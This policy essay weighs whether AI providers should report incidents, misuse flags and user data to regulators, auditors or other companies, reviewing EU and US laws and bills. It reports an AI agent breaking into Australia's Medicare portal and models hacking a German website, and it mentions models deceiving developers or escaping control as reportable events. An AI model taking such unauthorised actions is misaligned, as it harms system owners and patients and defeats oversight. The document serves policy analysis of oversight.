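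Threat indicators differ in how much they reveal about individuals. The address of a server that receives stolen files reveals little about any innocent person, but a hashed email address points to one individual, and every company that receives it can check it against its own customers. If the original flag was wrong, sharing the hash spreads a false accusation to those companies.

Live access is the best way to catch a provider that hides things, because the provider no longer chooses what the inspector sees. It is also the most dangerous arrangement if the inspector, or someone who steals the inspector's login, uses it to search for something else.

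### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines for a first report. A developer has two days after learning that its model was involved in a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

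Under the code, the developer should also explain the cause, including the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them. A European report can therefore include what a user typed, but only if it relates to a serious incident.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a lighter approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, but gives government bodies the means to check developers' claims. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger.

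The statute's definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, and harm from a catastrophe itself, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. Misuse by a customer therefore counts only if it causes a catastrophe. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, the report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer can provide all of this without disclosing conversations or users' names.

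Ziosi and colleagues think California will have to do more to "ensure that sufficient information on serious incidents is reported". They note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than the 15 days California allows.

SB 243, another California law, is the closest thing to a duty to publish counts of flags. It applies to companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The law forbids them to include any identifiers or personal information about users, and the office will publish the data.

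The counts will protect users well, but they will be as hard to interpret as totals of banned accounts. A fall may only mean that detection has got worse, and an operator that wanted a low number could make its classifier less sensitive.

None of these laws requires a provider to send a regulator its ordinary misuse flags.

### The bills in Congress

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closest of the federal proposals to requiring user data, but it has attracted less attention than the others. Introduced in June by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, it would give developers seven days to report certain events to the Secretary of Commerce. Most of these events concern models, such as one that tried to escape human control or one whose abilities could seriously help someone build a weapon or attack critical infrastructure. But each report would also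 have to identify "any known or suspected threat actor", who could well be a customer.

The bill allows the Secretary to pass these reports to intelligence agencies and the police. The bill bars courts and regulators from using a report against the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself, but gives users no equivalent protection. If a developer mistakenly named a security tester as a suspect, the tester could come under investigation because of a report he might never see, since the bill also exempts the reports from public-records laws.

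Three broader bills have appeared since July. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) relies on private auditors. Its July text, which its sponsor has since revised, would require large developers to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it. A licensed "independent verification organization" would also assess the very largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The assessment would cover the developer's "risk-monitoring", among other things, so the organization may want to see some of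 what the monitoring found. The July definition of an incident, like California's, covers a customer's misuse only after catastrophic harm.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it also relies on independent verifiers. In September, Schiff praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

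The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Its sponsors also want mandatory incident reports. One of them, Sara Jacobs, argued that "no industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception", in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, described the aim more mildly as "an outside set of eyes". Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

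Testing a model does not require users' conversations, because an evaluator can write the test questions and read the answers. But officials who do this work inside the company every day are physically close to its customers' data, so a law of this kind should specify whether they may look at it.

| Law or bill | Status | Main duty | Does it reach usage data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | In force | Report serious incidents | Yes, the inputs and outputs behind an incident |
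| SB 53 (California) | In force | Report critical safety incidents | Hardly; a short statement is enough |
| SB 243 (California) | In force; first counts due July 2027 | Count crisis referrals | Only as totals without identifiers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | Report incidents within 72 hours | Hardly |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Federal bill | Report dangerous behaviour and abilities of models | Yes, through suspected threat actors |
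| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Federal bill, since revised | Publish a framework and undergo audits | Possibly, when auditors assess monitoring |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Get approval before release | Mainly concerns models |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal draft | Admit government evaluators; report incidents | Mainly concerns models |

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

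For three months the government could not find out which records the agent had reached, look for the same weakness in other portals, or decide whether to tell patients. Another disclosure also came late. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's models had hacked into a German website in May. OpenAI officials had known about the hack for weeks but "kept it under wraps".

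The Medicare case is good evidence that victims can't rely on a provider to tell them promptly. It is weak evidence for sharing data about users, because the problem was an AI agent's actions rather than a customer's deliberate misuse. OpenAI could have told the Australian government which portal the agent entered, when and how, without disclosing anyone's conversation.

Existing American law would probably not have required a report either. Nobody was injured and the harm was far from catastrophic, so California's definition would apply only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a dangerous way. Moran's bill would probably cover the breach, because it lists a model's attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems. But the report would go to the US Commerce Department, which could share it with other American agencies, so Australia would still have depended on US officials to pass it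 on.

A duty to notify the victim would fix this more directly. It would also work for misuse by a customer, since a provider can tell a hospital that someone is attacking its network, and describe the method, without naming the customer. The deadline would have to run from the day the provider discovered the attack, as in the other reporting rules. A deadline would not help if the provider's monitoring missed the attack.

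### The case for a duty

Supporters of mandatory sharing rely on three premises.

*Providers have reasons to under-report.* An incident can cost a company customers, invite lawsuits and bring stricter regulation. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and several AI safety groups told the Senate that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns against surveillance, also distrusts the companies. It supports a New Jersey bill that would make chatbot companies liable for harm, because they "will not voluntarily prioritize user safety over profits" (quoted in EPIC's *Reclaim the Net*).

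The Medicare and German incidents support this premise. But companies also publish threat reports that make their products look dangerous, so they aren't completely silent. Under a legal duty to report, the company still decides first whether an incident must be reported. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how staff investigate a possible incident and then "analyze whether we have reporting obligations". A company that wanted to avoid a report could decide that an incident fell just short of the definition. California partly guards against this by also taking reports from the public, so an employee or a victim can report an incident that the developer left out.

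*Misuse crosses providers.* A customer whom one provider bans can sign up with another the same day. De Mello Barreto argues that this creates a need for a central system to warn other developers. He adds that public databases of AI incidents draw on press coverage, and so miss the failed attempts and suspicious patterns that providers see regularly. The claim that misuse crosses providers is well supported, since OpenAI has described operators who use different companies' models at different stages of their work. But it shows only that companies need to warn one another, which they could do without going through a government. Sharing warnings by either route would not stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

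*Outsiders cannot check what providers say.* A provider may claim that it caught every serious attack last year, but nobody else has the records. The coalition wrote in its letter that "Auditing of AI models must be both mandatory and conducted independently." A duty to send in reports doesn't solve the problem, because a report is one more claim by the company. Checking it requires an auditor who can test the company's systems or inspect a sample of its records.

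Together, the premises make a strong case for requiring providers to notify victims and regulators of incidents, warn other providers, and submit to audits. They don't yet justify sharing flags about individual users with a government. For that, supporters would also have to show that officials could do something useful with the flags that the provider could not, and that the benefit would outweigh the harm to people the classifier flagged by mistake.

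### The case against a duty

Opponents have at least six reasons for resisting, and each applies to some signals much more than others.

#### Surveillance by the state

A government that regularly received flags would learn which of its citizens had asked about weapons, drugs or hacking, whether or not they had done anything wrong. AI companies may also store what they have inferred about a user, as Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, pointed out at a meeting that Abdalla summarises. An agent connected to someone's email or browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and passwords, and officials who obtained its flagged session could receive all of these.

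Supporters can reply that American banks have reported suspicious customers for decades. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of customers and transactions, and report transactions above certain thresholds. De Mello Barreto explains that the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974 partly because the government could not get at the records directly without legal process. The requirements also covered specific kinds of transaction and had a clear connection to law enforcement. He suggests borrowing these features for AI and adding others:

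- Automated systems would look only for signs of catastrophic misuse, such as building a biological weapon.
- Providers could not send conversations in bulk unless a system had flagged them.
- They would delete what they had collected after a fixed period, unless a warrant required them to keep it.
- The police could not use the data for lesser crimes, even if they found evidence of them.
- An independent board would watch for a widening of the scope, and users could sue if someone misused their data.

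These limits would answer much of the objection, but a later government could relax them, so the risk of function creep would remain. Moran's bill contains none of the user protections on this list, and it lets the Secretary add new kinds of reportable events by regulation.

Reporting rules also encourage banks to report too much, because banks face penalties for failing to report a suspicious customer and hardly any for reporting an innocent one. AI companies would have the same incentive. Moran's bill sets a maximum penalty of $2 million for a violation, and each further day counts as another violation. If a report costs a company $2,000 to prepare, filing is cheaper whenever the chance of a $2 million penalty for not filing exceeds 1 in 1,000. Officials would then receive mostly reports that involve no misuse.

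#### Chilled speech

People may stop asking questions if they think the government might see them. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when the press revealed how widely American intelligence agencies monitored the internet. Reading an encyclopaedia is lawful, so many of the people who stayed away probably had nothing to hide. The study concerns Wikipedia, but people seem at least as likely to hold back from asking a chatbot that stores their name and past conversations.

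Whether required sharing leads people to censor their own questions depends on what they expect the government to receive. A yearly total or a notice about a hacked portal gives nobody a reason to do so. The objection is therefore serious for content and account-level indicators but negligible for counts and incident notices. A law would need to make this difference clear, because users who hear only that "AI companies must report to the government" may assume the reports include their conversations.

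#### A target for thieves

Gathering several companies' flags in one office would create a database that spies and blackmailers would want. It would list people doing sensitive biological research, companies with known security weaknesses, and many people who were merely curious. Official databases do leak. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and its partners published stories based on more than 2,100 confidential reports that banks had filed with the US Treasury about suspicious customers. That leak exposed wrongdoing, but someone with worse motives could have taken the same files.

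A central copy of this data would give attackers a second target and combine records that were separate, so supporters cannot fully answer the security concern by pointing out that providers already hold the data. A better answer is to have providers send less. If a regulator holds only incident notices, a breach would expose little about users, although a notice describing an unfixed weakness could still help an attacker.

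#### Trade secrets

A provider's detection methods are valuable to rivals and even more valuable to attackers. Flagged conversations may also contain trade secrets that belong to the customer, who may have had no say in whether they are shared.

Two of the federal bills address the first problem. The July FRONTIER Act calls for secure handling of reports and allows developers to redact what they publish, subject to rules on justifying the redactions. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, filing a report would not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege. These are reasonable answers to the provider's worry, but if nobody outside the department can read the reports, the public must trust the department instead of the company. Publishing a summary of each incident after the company has fixed the weakness would help. For the customer's secrets, however, the only reliable protection is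 to leave the content out of the reports.

#### Conflict with data-protection law

A European provider that shares personal data needs a lawful basis under the GDPR. A legal duty can supply one, but only if it comes from EU or member state law, so a duty under US law would not count. Under the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to transfer personal data is also generally enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. US law could thus require an American company with German customers to name a suspected German attacker while European law restricts sending the name.

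This conflict disappears if the report contains no personal data. It is also manageable if a European authority receives reports about European users and decides what to pass on. That step might take too long during an urgent attack, so the two sides would need to agree on a procedure beforehand.

#### A reason to stop looking

A duty to report what the provider finds might also lead it to look less, as already happens with encrypted messaging. Providers could move more customers to arrangements in which only the customer receives a full alert. They could also put the model on the user's own device, a possibility De Mello Barreto raises. A reporting duty therefore works better alongside an audit of the monitoring itself, so that a company gains nothing by switching monitoring off. The audit would have to accept leaving full alerts with the customer alone when the customer investigates them.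 Otherwise it would push providers back towards storing everything.

He also gives a reason to legislate that privacy advocates may find persuasive. Without clear legal limits, each company decides how far to cooperate with officials, and may give them more than the law requires. A statute that required providers to share certain information could also prohibit them from sharing other information.

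### An auditor in place of a ministry

Giving a private auditor access keeps conversations further from the police and the intelligence services. Auditors may also get this access soon. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

The July FRONTIER Act contains a fairly detailed version of this design. An organisation seeking a licence must submit a plan describing its methods, its experts' qualifications and any subcontractors. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. For the annual compliance audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, although the developer may pay for the work. A licensed organisation can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unsafe. It can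 keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy but the developer failed to act, which gives auditors good reason to record the problems they find.

Auditors may find it hard to stay independent in such a small field. Of the people who worked on Ziosi and colleagues' report, one has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests any of them acted improperly, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it.

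Data shared with an auditor can also reach the government. The July bill would let state attorneys general, who are prosecutors, sign up to receive certain reports and referrals. A government that can subpoena a provider can usually subpoena its auditor too. The auditor should therefore read whatever it needs on the provider's premises and take away only its conclusions, because keeping copies of flagged conversations would expose users in a second place.

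### Sharing between companies

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses. OpenAI lists the forum as one source of feedback it may use when assessing risks. A law could require every large provider to join a similar exchange without requiring them to send anything to the government.

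Sharing works best for facts about an attacker's equipment. Suppose a criminal uses one company's model to write malicious code and another's to sort stolen files. The first provider notices that the code sends data to a particular server and shares the server's address. The second searches its own traffic for that address and finds the requests to sort the stolen files, without either provider telling the other anything about its innocent customers.

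Sharing lists of banned people is riskier because one provider's mistake can spread to the others. Suppose five providers each ban one innocent user in 10,000, and an innocent person uses all five. If the providers act separately and make independent mistakes, the chance that she loses every service is practically zero. If they copy one another's bans, it rises to about 1 in 2,000. Providers should therefore treat a shared entry as a reason to investigate rather than ban, and entries should expire.

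A technique called private set intersection lets two companies compare lists without revealing them. Each company hashes its identifiers, such as email addresses, into numbers. The first company raises each number *h* to a secret power *a*, and the second raises each of its own to a secret power *b*. They swap results, and each applies its own power to what it receives. Since (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ equals (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ, an identifier on both lists produces the same number. The calculation uses a form of arithmetic that nobody can practically reverse, so the companies learn nothing about the identifiers that do not match.

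A company could still cheat by listing people it was curious about to see which ones matched. Someone would have to check that each list contained only accounts the company had banned. The method also fails against an attacker who uses a new email address each time.

### Testing the detector without reading conversations

An auditor can learn a lot about a provider's monitoring by using invented conversations. It opens accounts, some through business customers who agree to help. It uses some accounts to run harmless imitations of an attack, such as the four requests about one manufacturer, with a fictional company as the target. It uses others to ask innocent questions that an oversensitive classifier might flag, such as a vaccine researcher's. It then records which accounts the provider flagged, how long that took and what the provider did next.

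If the provider caught 84 of 100 planted attacks, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind would probably lie between 75 and 90 per cent. If it flagged none of 3,000 planted innocent conversations, its false-alarm rate for such conversations would probably be below 0.1 per cent. These tests measure the working system without any user's words leaving the provider.

Such a test depends on how closely the auditor can imitate real attackers and innocent users. Attackers invent methods that the auditor has not thought of, and innocent users behave more strangely than the auditor would expect. The provider might also recognise the auditor's accounts and watch them more carefully than the rest. Older accounts with an ordinary history, or a customer's existing account, would be harder to spot. The auditor can combine the tests with the hashed records described earlier, which would show whether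 the classifier had run on a random sample of other users' traffic.

Customer custody complicates this because, under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alert may reach only the customer. The auditor would need that customer's help to learn whether the monitor had detected anything. A regulator could require this help from a few large customers each year as a condition of the arrangement. The tests would also show whether the customer's own staff had read the alert.
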